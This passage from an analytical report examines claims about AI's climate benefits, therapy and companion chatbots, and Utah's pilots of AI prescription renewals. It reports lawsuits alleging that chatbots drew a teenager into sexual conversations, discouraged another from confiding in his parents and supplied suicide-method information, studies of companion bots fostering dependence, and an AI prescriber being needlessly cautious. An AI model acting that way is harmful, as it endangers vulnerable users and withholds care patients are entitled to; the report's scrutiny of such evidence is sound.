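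Only 26% of the claims cited a published academic paper. Another 29% cited corporate publications, 8% cited news media, institutions or unpublished research, and 36% cited nothing. Some references were very poor. For example, the IEA's claim that AI had cut fuel use on Carnival's cruise ships by 5% relied on a website called Sailor Speaks, which names no human authors.

Joshi classed 150 of the claims as being about "traditional" AI, such as systems that forecast wind or interpret satellite images. Only four concerned consumer generative AI, meaning general chatbots and tools that produce text, images or code. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One was that GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is not evidence about emissions.

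Environmental campaign groups commissioned the audit, and they oversold it. CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, an announcement from one of them, says that 74% of the claims are "unproven". Those are the claims that did not cite a published academic paper. A company may have sound measurements that it never submitted to a journal, and a claim that cites a paper may still be wrong.

The audit also counts each claim once, whether it concerns a thousand tonnes or a billion, and it doesn't examine the models behind the global estimates. Joshi classes specialised generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate science reports, as traditional AI, so the four claims don't include every claim about generative AI. He also wrongly reports that Stern's paper predicts a 36% cut in global emissions. The paper says that AI could bring emissions 36% closer to an ambitious target.

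### Stern's estimate

*Green and intelligent*, by Stern, Romani and colleagues, is the best attempt to show that AI will help the climate overall. They estimate that by 2035 AI could prevent 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year in just three sectors. They expect data centres, including those that do nothing for the climate, to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

They started with low-carbon products such as electric cars and rated each on price, appeal and availability, using a five-colour scale from dark green to dark red. They combined the ratings into a score and converted it into a market share in 2035, using curves that show how earlier technologies spread. They did this once assuming that AI helped the products and once assuming it didn't, and counted the difference as AI's contribution. They also estimated how much more efficient AI would make some of these products.

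| Sector | What AI does by 2035 in the estimate | Tonnes avoided a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Raises the output of wind and solar plants by up to 20% | 1.8 billion |
| Meat and dairy | Raises the market share of alternative proteins from 8–14% to 18–33%, or to 27–50% in the most ambitious case | 0.9–1.6 billion, or 1.7–3.0 billion |
| Cars | Gets more people to share vehicles, and makes electric ones cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 billion |

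More than half of the highest total comes from people giving up meat and dairy. AI would have to help make substitutes that taste right and cost no more, and consumers would have to switch to them on a huge scale within a decade.

Without meat and dairy, the estimate is still about 2.3 billion tonnes, more than data centres add even in the worst case. But most of that comes from wind and solar power. Better forecasts can reduce the electricity that grids waste, but they can't produce more wind or sunshine, so a worldwide gain of up to a fifth looks optimistic. The reference for this figure is listed only as "Paper on WIND POWER Efficiency from AI". If the gain were half as large, AI would save about 1.4 billion tonnes in electricity and cars together, less than the highest estimate for data centres.

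The paper leaves out rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to consume more. It also leaves out AI's effects on polluting industries, such as helping oil companies find and extract more oil. On the other hand, it covers only three sectors and doesn't account for data centres buying cleaner electricity than average.

Stern and colleagues don't expect the market to deliver these savings by itself. They call for an "active state" that pays for research, regulates data centres and directs AI towards useful purposes. Their figures therefore describe what AI could do with strong public support, which makes them a poor argument for leaving the industry alone.

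Six of the eight authors work for Systemiq, a consultancy that holds the data. The paper thanks Demis Hassabis, another senior Google executive and the founder of a company that grows meat from cells for their contributions and feedback. It declares no competing interests and lists a public research council and two climate foundations as funders. These ties make outside checks of the estimate more important, though they don't discredit it, and the data are available only on request. The paper itself criticises the Google and BCG study for not disclosing its full methods and for coming from companies that sell AI.

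### The International Energy Agency's figures

In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives this as around 5% of energy-related emissions. The IEA's estimate covers all uses of energy, but it is well below the 2.3 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues expect AI to cut from electricity and cars alone.

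People who quote the agency's figure often leave out its warning. According to illuminem, the agency saw "currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption, and said that without the right conditions AI's total effect on emissions "could be marginal" even in 2035. The obstacles include a lack of data, skills and infrastructure, which a more powerful chatbot would not necessarily fix.

Data centres' electricity use, meanwhile, rose by 17% in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and reached 485 terawatt-hours. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. By November 2026 the agency's projection was roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

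Kitson (2026) reports the agency's forecast that CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) adds that in 2030 gas will supply 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal will supply about half in China.

Data centres caused only about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 and should cause about 1% in 2030, according to Carbon Brief. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA projects data centre emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035. If that is right, AI would need to deliver only a quarter of the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of cuts to offset every data centre in the world. So it is quite possible that AI as a whole will reduce emissions, but this wouldn't show that building more of every kind of AI helps.

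### Crediting chatbots with the savings of other systems

People who argue for a net benefit subtract the emissions that all AI systems cause from the emissions they prevent. But the systems that prevent the most emissions may not be the ones that use the most power. Joshi cites a study by the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

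An example with invented numbers, in millions of tonnes a year, shows why adding them together is misleading.

| | Emissions caused | Emissions avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI | 30 | 400 | 370 fewer |
| General chatbots | 320 | 10 | 310 more |
| All AI | 350 | 410 | 60 fewer |

AI as a whole reduces emissions here, but the chatbots increase them, and the reduction would be six times as large without chatbots. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, has complained about this sales pitch. In a post that Joshi quotes, he wrote that the systems useful for the climate are mostly not the power-hungry ones, such as ChatGPT, and that "we can have the former without the latter". Rolnick has spent years promoting machine learning as a tool against climate change, so he can't easily be dismissed as an opponent of AI.

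The best reply is that the two kinds of AI are becoming harder to separate. General models now write the code for specialised ones and help scientists analyse data, as they do for Pierson's students. They might help design a better battery. Most of the audit's sources date from 2025 or earlier, so they would have missed much of this. Revenue from chatbots may also pay for scientific AI at companies such as Google.

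All of this is plausible, but each link needs its own evidence. A company that says its chatbot helps cut emissions should be able to name the battery, or say how much of the chatbot's revenue goes to climate research.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would examine one named system at a time and calculate

net saving = emissions without the system − emissions with it − emissions from building and running it.

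The first term is the hardest to establish, and it is where companies are most likely to exaggerate. In its 2025 environmental report, Google said that its Solar API, which uses AI to map how much solar power roofs could produce, would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. It compared this with about 1,000 tonnes from running the service in 2024. But Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes were everything the solar panels would save. Many of those homeowners would surely have bought panels anyway. (Whether wording like this breaks rules on misleading advertising is a separate question.)

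Google could compare similar towns with and without the Solar API and count the extra panels. Even if the service accounted for only 1% of the savings, that would be 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times what it emits. The service may well be very good for the climate, but it emits 1,000 tonnes a year and doesn't need a new power station, so its success doesn't justify building one.

Factories can run similar tests. The steelmaker in BCG's article could have switched its AI controls on and off in alternate weeks and compared fuel use per tonne of steel. It would also have needed to check whether lower costs led it to make more steel.

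Figures for chatbots' electricity use are often missing. Google has published the emissions from a single text query, but Joshi reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta don't disclose how much of their growth in energy use comes from AI. As with Waymo's mileage, the companies are the ones that could supply the figure.

### Schmidt's bet

At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the world would miss its climate targets anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. Joshi calls this sort of argument "tactical fatalism".

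The bet is better than that label suggests. If data centres emit 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, that is about 1% of today's emissions. If AI had even a 5% chance of cutting global emissions by a fifth, which breakthroughs in batteries or nuclear fusion could conceivably do, the expected cut would be about as large.

But each extra tonne of emissions adds to warming even if the world misses its targets. Schmidt also treats any limit on data centres as a limit on solving climate change. A rule that new data centres must run on clean power would raise costs and might delay some of them by a year or two. To justify burning gas instead, he would have to show that this delay would do more harm than the emissions from the gas. His bet is also only about the climate, and gas turbines do other kinds of harm.

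### The turbines in Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company installed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that state regulators counted 69 of them by July 2026, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes. People nearby describe a constant drone like a plane taking off, and one family's children say it keeps them awake.

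The turbines had no air permits. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it didn't need any, because the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. It estimated that the 27 turbines it knew of at the time could release about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports later allegations that put the total above 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

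These figures are allegations about what the turbines emit, and they don't show how much pollution people breathe. Air measurements are scarce. The city of Memphis tested the air on two days in June 2025 near xAI's first data centre there, which also used gas turbines, and reported no dangerous levels of pollution. But the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. A few weeks later the county gave that site a permit for 15 turbines. Akers reports in *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* that the site's neighbours have since filed a federal class action.

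In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, arguing that shutting down the turbines would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon is also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. But the NAACP is asking for pollution controls and fines, so the government would need to explain why Grok can't run on turbines with better filters.

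The court refused the government's request on 19 October. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's attempt to end the case. She ruled that the turbines don't count as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court. She has not yet decided on penalties or pollution controls.

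The fines could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the original 27 turbines counted as one violation, they would total about $1.2 billion a year. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts from those 27 turbines would earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Even the maximum fine might therefore cost less than waiting for a permit.

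A tonne of carbon dioxide that AI prevents in one country can offset a tonne that a data centre emits in another, because both affect the same atmosphere. Nitrogen oxides, however, do much of their harm near where they are released. If Schmidt wins his bet, people in Southaven will benefit from a safer climate along with everyone else, but that won't undo any damage the pollution has done to their lungs.

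## Chatbots offered as a remedy for loneliness and the shortage of therapists

Companies promise that therapy and companion chatbots will give cheap support at any hour to people who have no therapist or nobody to talk to.

Companies have promised that chatbots will help with loneliness and the shortage of therapists when their products were already available. Character.AI's app lets people chat with invented characters. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer said on a podcast in 2023 that the technology would be "super, super helpful to a lot of people who are lonely or depressed". In a May 2025 interview, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that for people without a human therapist, "everyone will have an AI".

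The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup estimate that more than a billion people are lonely. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

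### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thinking. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to get access to Therabot for eight weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

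Dartmouth reported that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average and anxiety symptoms by 31%. But these figures include improvement that would have happened anyway. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores on a 27-point scale fell in four weeks by 6.1 points among people using Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. Therabot's effect was therefore about 3.5 points, which is still a good result for four weeks.

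A treatment can easily outperform a waiting list, because the people on the list get no attention and may put off looking for other help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau call for comparing the chatbot with in-person therapy of similar length.

Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot had said. That is about one intervention for every four people who had access, or more than 250,000 for a million users at the same rate. Intervening that often would take far less of clinicians' time than treating everyone in person, but somebody has to monitor the conversations to know when to step in. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in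 mental health.

The largest trial of 2026 tested Kai, a chatbot that combines several kinds of therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Students who used Kai ended up about two points less anxious on a 21-point scale than either of the other groups. They were also less depressed than those on the waiting list.

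*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), a second report apparently on the same trial, gives the changes behind the two-point difference. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points among students using Kai and rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from other students getting worse. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful period, which would be valuable. But the group therapy did no better against anxiety than a waiting list, so outperforming it doesn't show that Kai can replace a good therapist.

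The Kai trial supports one part of the promise. Very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely ones and tended to improve more. But the trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders, and licensed clinicians reviewed any conversation that the software flagged as risky. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* points out that the students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% had dropped out by the three-month follow-up.

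The average benefit across many trials is smaller than Therabot's headline figures suggest. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes a pooled analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations, which would leave the average user less depressed than about 60% of the comparison group. They reduced anxiety by 0.19 standard deviations. These trials date from 2024 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

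Few trials have compared a therapy chatbot with a general one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no treatment, and found no significant differences in depression or anxiety. The trial was a small pilot, so it can't show that the two kinds of chatbot work equally well.

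### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Talking to a companion chatbot seems to make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured loneliness before and after conversations, and followed users for a week. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), research has found that chatting with a companion chatbot relieves loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger.

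But relief right after a conversation is only an indirect measure of being less lonely in general. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did, but had no more effect on loneliness. Even a chatbot that worked would have to beat pairing students up, which is very cheap.

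New students have plenty of people to meet, and the trial's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks chatbots might help people who are more isolated, such as the elderly. The students who texted each other had also met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an AI model to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship, then randomly assigned 2,028 participants to different versions. After a month of short conversations every weekday, people with the friendlier versions were no less lonely or depressed than people with the colder ones, but they were more attached to the chatbot and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

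Some participants wanted the chatbot more over the month but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of growing dependence. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional subjects with a friendly version instead of politics with a cold one. Companies often train chatbots on which replies people prefer in short tests, which favours friendliness even though its appeal wears off.

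*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they were at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so becoming lonelier may have led them to use ChatGPT more.

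Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who felt less connected to others went on to use social chatbots more. Greater use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not a significant change on a broader measure of social connection.

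A November 2026 experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would usually have got from AI.

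The effect was small, and the participants knew which group they were in. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who rely on it for company. But the result suggests that a useful assistant can make people slightly lonelier by giving them fewer reasons to talk to one another.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company. She alleged that Character.AI had designed the app to keep children hooked, and that its chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations and failed to get him help when he wrote about suicide. Other families later brought similar cases, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

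In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general then told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and age checks.

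The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and gave him information about suicide methods. They also say that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

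These are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is a serious weakness in a product that people use for company, since lonely or distressed users are the most likely to talk to it for hours.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million or so weekly users, about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

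The figures show how much good or harm ChatGPT's replies could do. They don't show that it made anyone suicidal, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are. OpenAI also reported that its latest model behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose especially hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but outsiders can't check this without its data.

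### Whose evidence it is

The trials with the clearest benefits tested chatbots that specialists had designed for therapy, with clinicians ready to step in. The lawsuits concern a companion app and a general assistant that millions of people used without such supervision. Heinz and colleagues wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". Even so, Therabot's results are sometimes treated as evidence for AI support in general.

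The products with the best evidence are not the ones most people use. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, with further trials finishing or about to start. Companion apps had hundreds of millions of users by then, and stricter rules for those apps would not have delayed Therabot.

The best defence of general chatbots is that people in distress already use them, often because they have nobody else. If ChatGPT refused to discuss anything emotional, some of these people would lose their only source of support. This is a good reason for OpenAI to make ChatGPT respond well in a crisis. It doesn't show that a chatbot needs to present itself as a friend or keep a distressed teenager talking.

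### Small gains for many and severe harm to a few

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot makes a year of life 1% better for each of a million users and contributes to the deaths of 20 teenagers who would otherwise have lived another 60 years. The users gain the equivalent of 10,000 good years and the teenagers lose 1,200, so the total is positive.

Drug regulators sometimes accept such trade-offs. In 2004 the FDA reviewed trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents and found that about 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The agency kept the drugs on the market but required them to carry its most prominent warning, partly so that doctors and parents would watch young patients closely.

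The FDA could make that decision because companies had measured the harm in placebo-controlled trials. Nobody has a comparable measurement for companion chatbots, and their benefit is just as uncertain. If a companion app does no lasting good, as the results from Kirk and colleagues suggest, then adding users doesn't produce a lasting benefit that could offset a death.

A net benefit also wouldn't show that the company had done enough. If it could prevent half the deaths by ending certain conversations or alerting a parent, and most users would lose almost nothing, its chatbot should be compared with that safer version. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI's mental health precautions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the harm the precautions are meant to prevent.

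The argument is weakest for children. None of the trials above was designed to study them, although Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions. By the standard of the medical research rules described earlier, which protect children in particular, a company could justify the risk to a 14-year-old only with evidence that the app helps teenagers, not by pointing to the benefits for lonely adults or to what it will learn for future users.

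Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors also shows that a company can protect children without taking the product away from adults, although age checks are imperfect and adults may have to give up some privacy.

### What regulators ask for

American regulators have responded in very different ways. The state laws in the table all date from 2025.

| Rule | What it covers | Evidence it asks for |
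|---|---|---|
| FDA rules on medical devices | Chatbots whose makers claim to treat a disorder | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Illinois | AI that provides therapy | None, because AI therapy is banned |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots | Safety testing, for companies that want a legal defence |
| New York | Companion chatbots | None, but they need a procedure for suicidal users |
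| California | Companion chatbots | Annual reports on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |

Only the FDA asks for proof of benefit, and whether its rules apply depends on what a company says its product is for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but one sold for friendship or "wellness" can usually avoid FDA regulation, even if many of its users are depressed. The rules therefore discourage companies from making specific, testable claims.

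General-purpose chatbots can also drive out products that have some evidence behind them. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with scripted replies that had been tested in several trials, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Users who still wanted to talk to a chatbot could easily switch to ChatGPT, which had met none of those requirements.

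The FDA's advisers on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then harder cases, such as one sold without a prescription. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, testified.

A month later the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected companies offer digital devices before authorisation for some conditions, including mental health problems, while collecting data on how patients do. As with accelerated approval, the pilot's value will depend on whether the FDA removes the products that fail.

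Illinois went much further. Its law lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and similar support, but bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients. The state can fine companies up to $10,000 for each violation. The law protects people from untested products sold as therapy, but it has no exception for a chatbot that has done well in trials. It would apparently rule out Therabot even under a therapist's supervision, while still allowing a general chatbot not marketed as therapy to discuss depression with anyone in the state.

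Utah's law gives a company a defence against some legal claims if it files a safety policy with the state. The policy must include testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a human therapist. This standard is demanding, but a chatbot could meet it without helping anybody.

The New York and California laws address the dangers described in the lawsuits. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human. California also requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. These rules are sensible and fairly cheap to follow, but a company can comply with all of them and still make untested claims about loneliness.

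California's legislature also passed a bill that would have put the burden of proof on developers. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors and that adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely. The second reason is a claim about future benefit, and it supports teaching teenagers about AI in school more than it supports letting companies offer them companion chatbots.

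## Utah's staged permission for AI to prescribe medicines

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe medicines. But since January 2026 an AI system made by Doctronic has processed renewals of existing prescriptions there, and in October another, made by Nolla Health, began issuing new prescriptions for acne. Both permissions are temporary and come with conditions. Regulators call this kind of scheme, which relaxes the rules for a company while supervising it, a *regulatory sandbox*.

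### How Utah grants an exception

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company can ask the office for relief from a state rule that blocks its product. The agency that enforces the rule must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and for medicines that agency is the state's licensing division. An agreement initially lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

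The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the first medical agreement. The licensing division promised not to penalise Doctronic for letting an unlicensed system renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and depression. In return, Doctronic must verify each patient's identity and prescription, have the AI ask about side effects and other medicines, pass difficult cases to a doctor, and report to the state every month. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

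A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription. Patients can still sue, but in the agreement the division promised not to discipline doctors who rely on the AI and do no more than put their names on its renewals. That is less strict than the office's FAQ, which says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched".

Utah can waive only its own rules. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore also depend on the FDA keeping to that plan.

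As with Japan's time-limited approvals, the permission ends if the state does nothing. Doctronic's 12 months began when it signed in October 2025, so more than two had passed before the service opened. The state avoided this problem in its contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which starts the 12 months when patients can use the product.

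### Doctronic's promise and its evidence

Doctronic's main argument is that many people fall ill or die because they don't take their medicine. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that this causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription.

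Even if both figures are right, they are for the whole country. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share would be roughly 1,250 deaths, about 375 of them due to friction. Pavelle also counts being unable to afford the medicine as friction, and a quicker renewal doesn't fix that. The AI might still save lives in Utah, but far fewer than the headline figure.

Before the pilot, Doctronic showed the state a study, co-written by its two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the doctor's in 99.2%. The results impressed Utah's commerce department, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while the pilot's AI has to judge whether someone should stay on a medicine for months. The study also didn't measure whether patients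 got better.

Under the original plan, a doctor would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every decision afterwards. After that, they would check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The office has since made the first stage stricter. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can advance. This is sensible, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would provide little evidence of how well the AI handles blood thinners.

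In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal 97% of the time. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

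Doctors also disagree with one another, so a better test is whether they disagree with the AI more often than with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that they don't. The state has also started an independent evaluation, which matters because the reviewers so far have worked for the company.

The AI didn't recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them for clinical reasons. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, said Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients the AI had delayed needlessly, but the cautious version's results wouldn't show that the tuned version was just as safe.

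### What 100 and 500 cases can show

Nolla's app is for adults with mild to moderate acne. It asks about their medical history, analyses photos of their faces and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

Its permission also has three stages. Physicians approve the prescriptions of the first 100 patients before a pharmacy receives them. They then review the AI's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. After that they check a weekly sample. (The office's FAQ differs slightly, and describes two physicians approving each early prescription and monthly checks of at least 10% of later ones.)

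To leave the first stage, the AI must have agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never missed a "hard stop", a rule that should block a prescription.

RAND's method for self-driving cars with no deaths also works for prescriptions with no serious errors. After n such cases, the highest error rate p that would still have a 5% chance of producing this record is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

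Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest likely error rate (95% confidence) | Errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages, as first planned) | 0.24% | 240 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm. For a blood thinner, even 0.24% would be worrying if the errors could cause serious bleeding. The limits hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, each limit doubles.

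Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases, so the pilot is "just a chance to do it live". Ten thousand cases without a serious error would lower the limit on the serious error rate to 0.03%, if the cases resembled those of real patients. But real patients may upload dark photos or forget to mention a medicine, and a live trial is the best way to find out how much that matters.

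Reviewing a sample of cases catches fewer errors than reviewing all of them. If the app treated 10,000 people a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases, physicians who reviewed a tenth of the cases would see one of the ten errors on average. In more than a third of months, they would see none. They would have to rely on patients to report the rest.

Utah has a good safeguard for errors that are detected. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then immediately go back to approving every prescription. This gives the company a reason to find the cause quickly.

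### Whether the pilots measure the benefit

The pilots mostly measure the AI's errors and how often doctors agree with it. Doctronic's agreement sets benchmarks for how often the AI approves renewals, how often doctors agree with it, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. Only renewal time comes close to measuring a promised benefit.

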